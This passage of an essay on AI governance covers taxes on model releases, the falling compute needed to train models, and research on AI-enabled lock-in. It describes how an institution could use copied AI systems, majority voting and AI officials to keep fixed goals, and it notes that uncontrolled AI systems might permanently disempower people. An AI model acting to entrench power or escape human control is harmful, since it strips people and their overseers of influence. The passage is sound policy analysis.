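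Pigou's rule also gives little protection once somebody has published a dangerous model. A second model with the same abilities adds almost nothing to the danger, so the correct tax on releasing it is close to zero, just as the factory paid no tax after its smoke had closed the laundry. The tax can be low even for the first release. If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model in six months, publishing now adds only six months of harm. Each developer's own decision then makes little difference, and if every developer's tax is set on that basis, the tax may stop nobody.

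Nobody can withdraw a research result either. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how this would reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model that now takes 100,000, if the rate stayed the same and each training run took equally long.

| Yearly reduction in the computation needed | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
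|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.8 |

To keep blocking models of the same ability, a limit on training computation would have to fall as fast as the computation needed to train them. Once a single chip was enough to train such a model, inspectors would have to monitor individual computers. Progress might slow well before then, but even at the lowest estimated rate, the limit would work for only a fairly short time unless governments also restricted research.

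An early tax on computing power would make experiments more expensive and so might slow research. It would also increase the reward for finding methods that need fewer chips, much as higher fuel prices encouraged car makers to develop alternatives to combustion engines. The net effect is uncertain, and a later tax could not undo the discovery of a method. Barnett suggests restricting research that makes AI more capable in general. He thinks this may be easier while few people can advance the frontier, because governments could interview them regularly and would notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. It would be much harder if researchers moved to an uncooperative country or if AI systems could do the research themselves.

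### Institutions that preserve their own goals

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could let a government or other institution keep the same goals for millions of years. They define a feature of the distant future as locked in at some moment if it is notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction would count, as would everyone in power permanently adopting one set of values.

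Arthur's lock-in also reduces uncertainty, but it results from many separate choices, and a large enough subsidy can change them. In Finnveden and colleagues' main example, a powerful institution intends the outcome and prevents change.

The philosopher William MacAskill considers their definition of lock-in the best but finds the word awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can leave, although a dictator might be able to change his regime and never want to. The outcome also doesn't have to stay constant. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change greatly over the centuries, but which country had won could still affect how well things went. Finally, no clear line separates a "significant" fall in uncertainty from a smaller one. MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent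 path-dependence", for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last about as long as civilisation does and predictably make the future better or worse.

He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. If the future were equally likely to be good or bad, news that moved the chance of a good future from 50% to either 79% or 21% would reduce the variance by that much. That is a large change, but the outcome would still be uncertain, which is another reason the term "lock-in" can be misleading.

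#### Copied systems and fixed goals

Finnveden and colleagues first consider how AI could preserve an institution's goals. Later generations can argue about what the drafters of a written constitution meant. An institution could instead store an AI system that understood the drafters' aims in detail and consult it about new cases. The institution could keep many copies of the system and correct errors by majority vote. If each of three copies of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption before the next check, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in different places would also protect the system from a local fire or earthquake.

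The institution must then act on those goals. AI systems could replace the officials, soldiers and police whose loyalty might change. The values of systems that learn from experience might also drift, so the institution could regularly reset them or have fresh copies of the original system review important decisions. A majority vote among copies would correct random drift but not an error they all share. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very cautious institution could avoid situations that might change its systems' values, even if this meant halting progress in philosophy or technology.

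Finally, the institution must survive opposition. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic power, which would let it watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building comparable forces. They consider the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems would remain faithful. The argument depends on a reliable way to give AI systems the intended goals, which nobody has found. They do not think ordinary politics would return if this failed, because uncontrolled AI systems might permanently disempower people.

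These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely, but they are still very strong. An institution must keep its risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million a year to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

#### Why the past might not be a guide

No human government has come close to that record, and history gives good reason to expect continued change. The Nazi "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes of change could disappear, namely foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI officials would not grow old or join a coup. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles.

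This shows that past instability need not continue, but the institution would have to remove nearly every cause of change. If each of the four causes has a 1% chance of ending a regime each year, the average regime lasts about 25 years. Eliminating three of them raises this only to 100 years. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they did not age.

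MacAskill argues that leaders could achieve permanence in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For the government to last indefinitely, its yearly risk of failure must fall faster than the periods lengthen. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving the first ten, about 10,000 years in total, is 35%, and it almost certainly fails eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves from one period to the next, its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%. AI might make such a fall in risk possible, but no institution has shown that it can be sustained for long.

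A later tax could not undo such control, because the institution would decide what to tax. An earlier tax on AI development could delay it but would not determine who eventually gained power. It would also be hard to know whether to tax or subsidise the first steps. Finnveden and colleagues note that the same methods could preserve a dictatorship or protect basic rights, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. Measures against other AI dangers can raise the same problem. Widespread surveillance might prevent catastrophic weapons, but MacAskill warns that it could also help those in power stay there.

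### What rests on observation, models and conjecture

There is observational evidence that companies have become dependent on particular AI models, but DoorDash's estimate suggests that most of this dependence is still cheap to reverse. The chairmen's warning about years of work and billions of dollars is a forecast based mainly on telecoms equipment. It could come true if models spread further into other products, which would also make their owners harder to identify.

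The claim that nobody can recall published weights does not depend on a forecast, because people can already copy and run them. How much harm a release causes depends on what the model can do and how quickly others can defend themselves. The present concentration of chips has also been observed, as has the past fall in the computation needed for training, although estimates of that fall differ enormously. Barnett's ratings of what governments could reverse are informed judgements, not measurements.

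Arthur's model explains why switching could become harder as a network of users grows, and the mathematics of error correction shows that an institution could preserve information for a very long time. Neither shows that Qwen users will become locked in or that an AI system will keep pursuing the goals it stores.

The idea that humans could irreversibly lose influence is a conjecture, but the mechanism is plausible. We can observe its early steps, for instance by measuring how much of a government's revenue still comes from people's work. Control that lasts for millions of years is much more speculative, because it requires AI systems that do not yet exist, a way to give them reliable goals, and a power that no rival can challenge.
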